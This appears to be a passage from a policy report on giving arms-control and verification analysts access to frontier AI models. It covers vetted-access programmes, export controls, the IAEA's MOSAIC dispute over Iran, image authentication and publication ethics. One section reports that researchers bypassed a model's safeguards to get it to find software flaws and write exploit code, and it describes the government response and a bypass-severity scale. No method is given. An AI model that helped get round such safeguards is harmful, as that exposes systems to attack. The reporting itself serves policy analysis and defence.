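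The top level works differently too, because secrecy law already governs the most dangerous nuclear information. A company can't decide to share American weapon design data with a customer, however well it has vetted them. Hardly any of the tasks that analysts do with AI require such data, and the few people who need it would have to use the government-controlled facility.

### What the developers' programmes cover

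OpenAI and Anthropic already run vetted programmes, all of them for biology or cyber security.

Organisations that do legitimate life science work can apply for access through OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*. They must prove their identity and show that the research fits their mission. Approved uses include medicine, vaccine development, biosecurity and regulatory compliance. An approved customer needs channels for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by its own staff, and a named person who oversees access. It must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse or a break-in. OpenAI can suspend access whenever it judges that necessary, without a refund.

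GPT‑Rosalind is a separate model for more advanced biological research. Eligible organisations worldwide have been able to get it since 11 September, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* says that they need a business contract and OpenAI's approval, and that the special plan for academic laboratories is open only to American universities. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes another route for selected institutions and acknowledges that the normal safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing useful work.

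Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes two programmes. The Cyber Verification Program loosens the cyber safeguards for people who defend computer systems. The Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model as the public Fable 5.1 but with fewer restrictions on biology and all other safeguards in place. In September 2026 only a set of American organisations could use Mythos 5.1, though Anthropic was working with the US government to admit others, including foreign partners.

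None of these programmes lists arms control, nuclear safeguards or chemical weapons verification among its purposes. A researcher on biological weapons might qualify under biosecurity. A nuclear analyst would have to apply as something else and would gain little from approval, since the programmes loosen restrictions on biology or hacking but not on nuclear topics. An OPCW chemist might benefit if a biology programme also relaxed the toxicology filters, but neither company promises that to verification staff.

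A programme for analysts could rest on an existing principle. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* states that frontier AI should favour the people who prevent, detect and respond to biological threats, and that vetted partners should get stronger tools for this. Inspectors do the same job for nuclear and chemical weapons. There are only a few hundred inspectors and perhaps a few thousand outside analysts, so the market is small, and a company that misjudged an applicant would face terrible publicity. These reasons may explain the lack of such a programme better than any technical obstacle does.

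Some of the existing terms would also need to change. OpenAI's biology terms require customers to cover the company's losses if they break the rules, except for government bodies that are legally barred from agreeing to this. The exception doesn't mention international organisations, and the IAEA's lawyers would want it to. The logging problem is easier to solve. Under a scheme that Anthropic began introducing in autumn 2026, business customers store their data on cloud systems they control, and by default their own staff do any human review. An inspectorate could then use an online model for public material without the provider building up a record of which countries the inspectorate asks about.

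### The directive of 12 June 2026

A government can overrule a company's vetting of users. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer restrictions for a small group of partners. Three days later the US Commerce Department sent the company a letter, which an American official confirmed, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company couldn't tell users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

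According to Anthropic, the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company later learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic reports that weaker models it tested, including some from competitors, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tried could write the same code. By Anthropic's account, then, the order responded to capabilities that were already widely available.

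The government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, then lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but raises more false alarms in ordinary programming work. It also promised the government earlier access to new models, faster reports of serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research. Fortune (2026) described this as a reset in a turbulent relationship, and cited a Politico report that officials had earlier asked the company to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

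The settlement covered only those two models. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* points out that Washington could do the same to any company's future model.

### Nationality rules in Vienna and The Hague

The IAEA and the OPCW recruit from countries around the world, including some that are rivals. Under the June order, nearly all of their staff would have counted as foreign nationals. Just Security describes a letter that required a licence for every destination as well as every foreign person, which might also have applied to an American inspector working in Vienna.

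Under a rule much older than AI, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export. Lawyers call this a deemed export, and the law treats it as an export to that person's country. The person's employer and purpose do not change which country that is. The rule can apply to a model's answers even when the model itself is not controlled, because some answers may qualify as controlled technology.

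An American, a Brazilian and a Chinese national might work together in Vienna using an American online model, with the Brazilian reviewing the American's work. If an answer includes controlled technical information, the American may be able to read it, but the Brazilian may need a licence and the Chinese national's application for one may be refused. An inspectorate that followed such rules would lose the independent check on its AI output, and the accused government could easily reject a finding that only some nationalities had been allowed to examine.

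American law leaves some room to give analysts access. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) describes an exception to the main export rules for international organisations that work with the United States or an allied government on counterproliferation. It covers official use, so it could plausibly apply to some work in Vienna and The Hague. U.S. agencies can also issue authorisations that last several years and cover repeated transfers to named recipients. Neither route is automatic, and a first licence can take a month or more. The separate rules for military technology are stricter and include a policy of refusing licences for Chinese nationals. It is also unclear whether an exception written for ordinary exports would still apply if the government issued an order restricting a particular AI model.

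Bloomfield and colleagues want regulators to create a safe harbour for people who test models for biological dangers, with security checks, records and audits, and to address testing for nuclear and chemical dangers at the same time. Verification staff could use a similar exemption. It would have to cover the whole organisation, because exempting only selected nationalities would split the team again.

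Until one exists, an inspectorate can limit the damage by knowing where it depends on a restricted model. A translation tool or search product may send requests to such a model without the user noticing. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's advice to businesses, recommends listing every such connection and preparing to block or reroute it. The IAEA's chatbot runs offline, so it would have kept working when access was suspended in June.

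### Security against openness

The case for restricting access is serious. A government that learns of a bypass can't know at first how much it exposes, and it can't recall answers users have already received. There was also no agreed scale for the severity of a bypass. Just Security adds that models inside a laboratory can be more capable and less restricted than public ones, and can produce controlled information on demand. A foreign state may also pressure its citizens abroad. If Allison and Herzog's fast scenario is close to the truth, limiting access is one of the few measures that still works.

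These reasons support restricting the most dangerous functions quickly, but they justify a rule based on nationality much less well. Under American rules on military technology, nationality alone need not bar someone. One provision lets an organisation screen staff for regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with those countries' agents, and business ties there. Just Security recommends this kind of vetting for AI companies' employees, with deeper checks for more sensitive work. Inspectorates could adopt it without much change because they already limit each person to the information their job requires. They would have to run the checks themselves, since member states would hardly accept an American agency deciding which inspectors are trustworthy.

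Louise Marie Hurel argues more broadly against the present approach in *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) commentary that gives her own views. She accepts that some models need graded access, but objects that companies and officials set the grades privately, without published criteria or a way to appeal. She expects three results from this.

Access is fragmented because every company has its own tiers, and some security researchers don't know what kind of access they have received. A verification institute approved by one provider would have to start again with the next. Allies also learned from the June order that they could lose access to a model overnight, which encourages governments to build their own or rely on open-weight models, many of them Chinese. This could undermine nonproliferation, because both honest and dishonest users would move to systems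 that nobody monitors.

The last is capture. A company that negotiates alone with its government has little power to refuse its demands, so officials can shape what the company sells and to whom. This matters to analysts because if Washington could decide which institutes get the best tools, a finding against a US rival would look less independent, even if nobody had interfered with it.

Hurel proposes a shared public standard based on old principles of information security. People should get only the access they need, for a limited time, and somebody should be able to withdraw it. She concedes that standards take longer to write than orders, and suggests agreeing first on a common vocabulary and on what triggers a review. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have begun work on a related scale that rates a bypass by how much it adds to existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easily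 someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. Such a scale might have given officials something to consult in June before they cut off every foreigner. It would be more convincing if people outside the four companies helped set it.

That work could take place at the series of meetings that Shaw and colleagues helped to start at Asilomar, California, in April 2026, where AI companies, governments and weapons specialists discussed nuclear and biological risks. The series has seven principles, including one on globally inclusive governance and another on the responsible use of AI in verification. The next conference is due in April 2027. At the obvious official forum, the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, negotiators deleted every mention of AI from their draft and then failed to agree on a final document.

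### Three applicants

Three invented cases show how these rules would work in practice.

The first is a Brazilian analyst at the IAEA who studies procurement. She passes every identity check easily because the IAEA has a known mission, an official email domain and its own security office. She would have trouble only at level 4, where the provider asks for project papers, because hers are confidential. The IAEA should vouch for her and name the type of work.

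She needs less access than her credentials could get her. For public material, she wants a strong hosted model with a looser filter on background questions, so that it explains industrial equipment and translates company websites without constant refusals. Confidential files stay on the IAEA's local model. She has no use for weapon design information, and if she did, she shouldn't get it from a software company. The IAEA would hold the logs, and her account would end with her contract. The weak point is nationality, because another order like June's would cut off the online half of her work. She needs a tested substitute for that case.

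The second applicant works at a five-person institute in Nairobi, founded two years ago, that tracks trade in chemicals with military uses. She writes from a free email address and has published one report. An automated check would probably reject her. A person could read the report, look at the institute's website and talk to her by video within half an hour. Reviewing all 2,000 applicants in the earlier example this way would take about 1,000 hours, or six months' work for one employee, which a large AI company can easily afford.

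Terms like those of OpenAI's biology programme would be a bigger obstacle. Five people can hardly separate duties or run background checks on each other, and a promise to cover a large company's losses could ruin them. But most of her work is matching customs records to public control lists and recognising chemicals under several names, which a public model can do. She may need one extra permission, to ask about the lawful uses and hazards of listed chemicals without being sent to a weaker model. The provider could grant this through a hosted account for six months at a time, exclude questions about production, and review the pattern of her queries at renewal. A Kenyan university or a regional verification network could vouch for her if the provider accepts references from outside Europe and North America. She should first test the weaker model on 20 old questions, since it may be good enough.

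The third works alone under a pseudonym, establishing where and when people filmed alleged chemical attacks. Other investigators respect his published work. He has no institution and may have good reason not to send a company his passport. One of the experts who advised on the biological framework warned that researchers who identify themselves could become targets of intimidation. This investigator fails the affiliation test at level 2, unless a reviewer accepts his record instead, and the identity test at level 3.

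Almost nothing he does requires restricted knowledge. Reading a shop sign, comparing a skyline with satellite images and translating a caption are all level 1 tasks, and the public model will do them. If he needs to know whether a metal fragment belongs to a particular munition, he can send the picture to an archive that runs a trained detector and get back a short list of matches, without having access to the detector himself. For a question about the chemical itself, he should ask a chemist, because readers will give a named chemist's answer more weight than a chatbot's.

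If the pseudonymous analyst later needs more access, a newsroom or archive that knows his identity could open a vetted account and let him work through it. The provider would deal with an organisation it can check, and he would keep his pseudonym. Because the organisation would be responsible for questions it didn't write, it would want to read his logs, and he would have to trust it with them.

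## Turning an AI-assisted lead into an accepted finding

Even a capable model with no restrictions gives an analyst only a lead. To turn it into a finding, the analyst has to convince people who weren't involved, some of whom would prefer the finding to be wrong. That means recording how the lead arose, confirming it from a source the model didn't use, checking that the evidence is genuine, and hearing the accused state's response. In 2025 the IAEA was involved in a dispute about the first step.

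### Did an algorithm accuse Iran?

On 31 May 2025 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, reported that Iran had not credibly explained undeclared nuclear material and activities at three sites: Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad. According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the sites were part of an undeclared nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s. On 12 June, the day before Israel attacked Iran, the IAEA's governing board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. It was the first such finding in nearly two decades (Alvira, *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA*, 2026).

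Critics soon claimed that the accusation had come from AI. According to the Ron Paul Institute's *The key nuclear allegation that started the war* (2025), its source was Mosaic, a $50 million system from the American company Palantir that infers hostile intent from indirect signs. Klarenberg (2025), in *The IAEA's MOSAIC Weapon*, thought it highly probable that corrupted data had triggered unjustified inspections, and warned that cooperating states might be being "mapped for war". Byline Times (March 2026) repeated the claim that Palantir had informed the assessments that led to the strikes.

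MOSAIC is a broader project than these accounts suggest. The IAEA (2018) describes it as a three-year overhaul of the safeguards department's software, in which 150 in-house staff developed more than 20 applications at a cost of €41 million. The IAEA's announcement doesn't mention Palantir, but Bloomberg's *Peter Thiel in Eye of Iran Storm as Deadline Looms for Trump* (2018) cites IAEA documents that place a Palantir tool at the "analytical core" of the platform. The tool mapped links between people, places and material, and helped inspectors plan and justify unscheduled visits.

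Many of the critics' details come from that Bloomberg article, so their accounts aren't independent of each other, and some details changed as they were repeated. Bloomberg counted 60 unscheduled inspections in Iran between 2016 and May 2018. In the Ron Paul Institute's article, this became suspicion cast on more than 60 sites.

The accusation probably did not appear suddenly in 2025. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report* (2025) traces the IAEA's questions to its evaluation of information in 2018 and 2019. But Palantir's software was already in use by then, so it may have helped raise those questions. The IAEA based its 2025 report on "all safeguards-relevant information available", which could include the software's output.

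Iran's government made different objections. Its deputy foreign minister said the report rested on fabricated data from Israel, according to Iran International's *Iran says IAEA report is political, based on 'fabricated data' from Israel* (2025). Iran's formal reply, *INFCIRC/1297*, attributed contamination at the locations to sabotage or other malicious acts. The reply disputes the cause of the contamination but not its existence, which doesn't depend on whether software suggested where inspectors should look.

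Grossi answered the Palantir claim at a press conference in New York on 29 October 2025, rejecting the idea that the IAEA blindly followed "some mysterious AI platform" and saying that AI helps to filter and order information while inspectors draw the conclusions. This wording comes from Citizen Portal's *Grossi* (2025), an AI-written summary that carries a warning that it may contain mistakes. UNifeed's *UN / IAEA Grossi Presser* (2025), the UN's selection of verbatim excerpts, includes Grossi's denial that an IAEA report had led to war but not the exchange about Palantir. Anyone quoting that exchange should check it against the UN's 37-minute recording. Automatic transcripts also need checking. The UN's transcript of a June 2026 press conference with Grossi misspells the Swiss resort of Bürgenstock in three different ways.

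Grossi's distinction between sorting information and drawing conclusions doesn't fully answer the critics. The IAEA said in 2018 that MOSAIC had increased the open-source items it collected from tens of thousands a year to 140 million. With a safeguards staff of about 870, that is more than 160,000 items per person, so software has to select what nearly everyone reads. That selection influences where inspectors go and what they find, even if they draw every conclusion themselves.

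Public evidence supports the claim that a Palantir tool helped plan inspections, but it doesn't show that the tool produced the May 2025 findings.

Palantir's other customers raise a separate concern. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes how the US military used Maven, another Palantir product, to collect information on enemy positions during the 2026 war. A state could reasonably object to inspectors who share a software supplier with the armed forces attacking it, even if no data pass between the two systems.

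### Records that would test the claims

Each claim in the dispute calls for a different record:

| Claim | Record that would test it |
|---|---|
| Software produced the allegation | The date and source of the first lead on each location, and what staff added later |
| Inspectors draw the conclusions | Who approved each step, their reasons, and cases in which they overruled the software |
| Israel supplied fabricated data | The origin of each document, the checks on it, and whether the finding stands without it |
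| Sabotage caused the contamination | Sampling dates, custody records and Iran's evidence of sabotage |
| The IAEA gave Israel the software's output | Logs of who opened or exported the files |

The last claim appears in the Ron Paul Institute's article, which mentions leaked documents but doesn't reproduce them. Logs could help because the new applications have configurable access controls, according to Abazi and Coyne (2018), in *The Modernization of Safeguards Information Technology (MOSAIC)*.

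A simple test of an AI-assisted finding is to remove everything the software contributed and ask whether the remaining evidence is enough. If samples and the failure of other explanations support the finding, its truth doesn't depend on the software. But the software could still have directed more scrutiny at one state than at another. To check for that, a second team could choose leads from the same material without the software, and reviewers could compare the two lists.

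The IAEA probably can't publish these records, since they contain states' confidential information and may expose sources. It has used internal peer review for its evaluations of states, but people who think the IAEA is biased won't trust that. A small panel of cleared experts would be more persuasive, especially if some came from states that voted against the June resolution. The panel could publish whether the records support each step without releasing the records themselves.

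Independent analysts can publish more because they have fewer secrets to protect. For a lead from satellite images, they should record the tool's version and settings, the image identifiers and dates, and what a person concluded before seeing the tool's answer. They should also save the output, because a provider may change or withdraw the model, as Anthropic had to do in June 2026.

The record should also state how many places the tool searched, because a wider search turns up more accidental matches. Readers can't tell from a published picture of one matching building whether the tool searched ten buildings or a million.

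### Forged, altered and misleading images

During the June 2025 war, social media users shared pictures of an Israeli F-35 fighter that Iran had supposedly shot down. BBC Verify, the BBC's fact-checking team, found that in one widely shared image the people around the wreck were as large as nearby vehicles, and the sand showed no sign of an impact. A TikTok video of another supposed shootdown, with about 21 million views, came from a flight simulator game. These fakes made Iran's air defences look far more successful than any authenticated footage did.

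The flaws in the F-35 picture exposed it as fake because the forgery was crude. Image generators have improved since, so finding no flaws is now weak evidence that an image is real. An image's source is better evidence than its appearance. An analyst can ask the supplier of a satellite picture whether it took the image at the stated time, and obtain the original file. If the supplier can't help, images from another satellite on nearby dates may show whether the building or the damage was there. Shadows should also fit the stated time of day, and roads and older buildings should match earlier images.

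These checks are harder when suppliers withhold images, as they have for parts of the Middle East since March. Comparison is then less likely to expose a forgery, and the analyst may have to label a picture "unconfirmed" and leave it out of the argument.

Software that detects AI-made images can help with sorting. When fakes are rare, most of its flags will be false alarms, as in the satellite search, but when fakes are common, the main problem is the fakes it misses. During a war, perhaps half of the images that strangers send in are fake. Even if a detector catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags only 5% of genuine images, about one in ten of the images it passes will then be fake.

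An authentic picture can also mislead. On 2 July 2020 Iran's atomic energy organisation released a photograph of what it called an incident at an "industrial shed" under construction. Six days later the Institute for Science and International Security published an analysis with overhead images of the site. *Understanding Nuclear Threats* (Zegart 2023) compares the two and notes that the overhead images gave a very different impression. The shed was a workshop for assembling centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Testing the photograph for forgery would not have revealed the problem, which was the choice of angle and description.

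Documents need the same scrutiny. In 2018 Israel announced that its agents had taken 55,000 files and 183 CDs on Iran's nuclear work from Tehran. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group told Bloomberg that even a little false information among them could trigger many unnecessary inspections. Andreas Persbo, then head of VERTIC, similarly warned about false assumptions in analysis software: "You'll end up convincing yourself that shadows are real."

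An inspectorate can test a document by checking something it predicts, such as uranium traces at a named address. Finding the traces is strong confirmation only if whoever supplied the document couldn't also have planted them. Iran's two objections together imply that Israel could have both supplied the documents and planted the traces. According to UN News (2025), Grossi told the board that Iran had either not answered the IAEA's questions or not given technically credible answers, and that it had tried to "sanitise" the locations. A supplier's opportunity to plant evidence still belongs in the record, along with the reasons for accepting or rejecting planting as the explanation.

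### Stating confidence and hearing the other side

The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, a June 2026 report to its board, contains a good example of how to handle a lead. The IAEA had seen regular vehicle activity around the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where Iran had stored enriched uranium, and the report cites commercial satellite images as the source. On 6 February the IAEA told Iran what it had observed and asked to inspect the relevant parts of the complex. Iran replied the same day that the complex had been "subjected to illegal military attacks", which didn't explain the vehicles. The IAEA included the reply in its report and didn't claim that anyone had moved the uranium.

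The vehicles could have belonged to repair crews, guards or people moving material, and it apparently wasn't possible to tell which from the images. An independent analyst should explain such alternatives to the public. The passage also leaves out whether software had picked out the vehicles, which readers need to know to judge the MOSAIC dispute.

The IAEA distinguishes what it has verified from what it has estimated. In one report, it estimated Iran's stock of uranium enriched up to 60% at 440.9 kg on the day the 2025 attacks began, and added in a footnote that it had verified 432.9 kg of this. A language model summarizing the report could easily keep the larger figure and drop the footnote.

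Similar care would have avoided some of the confusion in June 2025. Grossi had told the board that the IAEA couldn't provide assurance that Iran's programme was exclusively peaceful. On 17 June, after the attacks began, he told CNN that the IAEA had no evidence of a systematic effort to build a nuclear weapon. The two statements are compatible, although critics took the second as a belated admission. The IAEA hadn't found a weapons effort, but it couldn't rule out undeclared activity. The board's finding was about a separate matter, Iran's failure to cooperate fully and promptly over undeclared material.

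An analyst publishing a finding should keep such statements apart and say what evidence would change their mind. Phrases like "consistent with a weapons programme" need particular care because many harmless activities are also consistent with one.

The IAEA also circulated Iran's reply to the 2025 report, so readers could compare the arguments. Before publishing, an independent analyst can send questions to the government concerned and to any company named in the draft. The questions may warn them, so the analyst should first save the images and web pages that support the finding. The published report should mention any refusal to answer, without treating it as evidence of guilt.

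### Deciding what to publish

In July 2019 the Stanley Center for Peace and Security, an American policy organisation, and Open Nuclear Network brought analysts, journalists and satellite companies together to discuss such decisions. Open Nuclear Network's report on the meeting, *The Gray Spectrum*, argues that public analysis has done much more good than harm. It gives journalists and officials information that governments can't or won't release. But most of the participants had taught themselves ethics, and many knew of no guidance for their work.

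The report draws on a 1987 study for the US Congress, which foresaw five ways publishing satellite images could cause trouble. A publisher might reveal a military operation, provoke a government by exposing something it considers sensitive, make a crisis harder to manage, give intelligence to a third party, or start a crisis by misreading the images. Workshop participants had also worried that an analysis might help a state fix faults in its nuclear programme.

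Forty-eight hours after the tsunami that crippled Japan's Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011, one participant had a satellite image showing that the damage was much worse than the official evacuation zone implied. She thought she might be the only person who had it. Publishing it could have helped residents protect themselves, but it could also have caused panic and hindered rescuers. She had four hours to decide, and sent the image privately to contacts in several governments and organisations.

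An analyst has options between publishing everything and staying silent, such as disclosing a finding privately. But a government that receives an image of a suspected weapons site may use it to choose a target, and it could use a published location the same way. After the attacks on Iran, an analyst can no longer treat this as a remote possibility. Sharing the finding with the IAEA first is usually safer, although the IAEA can't always act on it, and staying silent afterwards may leave the public uninformed.

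The Stanley Center's *Ethics in the Age of OSINT Innocence* (2020) recommends a ten-step method from the Markkula Center, an ethics institute in California. Analysts establish the facts, identify who has a stake, and compare the options on harm, rights, fairness and the common good. They then imagine explaining their choice to a television audience, and later review how it turned out. Participants also wanted peer review and an ombudsman to investigate complaints. Many liked the idea of an ethical code, though the report notes that there is little evidence that codes improve behaviour. According to the report, Open Nuclear Network later planned internal peer review, outside consultation and red teaming, in which colleagues look for flaws in an analysis.

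Outside review takes time, and analysts feel pressure to publish first. AI makes this worse by shortening every step except the checking. An editor can slow things down by asking for written answers to these questions:

- Can someone outside the team trace each claim back to an original image or document?
- How many places or records did the tool search, and how many of its flags did analysts reject?
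- What supports the finding without the model's output?
- Could one person or government have produced both the lead and its confirmation?
- Who checked that the images and documents are genuine, and how?
- What is the best harmless explanation, and does the text include it?
- Have the government and anyone else named in the text had a fair chance to reply?
- Who could get hurt if the finding is right, and who if it is wrong?
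- Do readers need the exact location, the names and the full-resolution image?
- What would be lost by waiting a week or telling an inspectorate first?
- Who will correct the report if it is wrong, and how will they reach the people who repeated it?

If the evidence doesn't support the finding without the model's output, or nobody can show that the key image is genuine, the editor should hold the report. If the concern is that publication could cause harm, leaving out some details may be enough. An editor can remove a worker's face or a company's name without weakening a finding about a building. Hiding the building's location is harder, because anyone with access to satellite images may be able to match the roads and rooflines, as Kristensen did with a few seconds of Chinese television footage.

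Corrections matter because errors outlast the articles that introduced them. Bloomberg's 60 inspections had become 60 suspect sites seven years later, and a correction to one article wouldn't have reached the others. An analyst who finds a mistake should therefore keep the original page online with the correction at the top, and write to the journalists, officials and database owners known to have used it.
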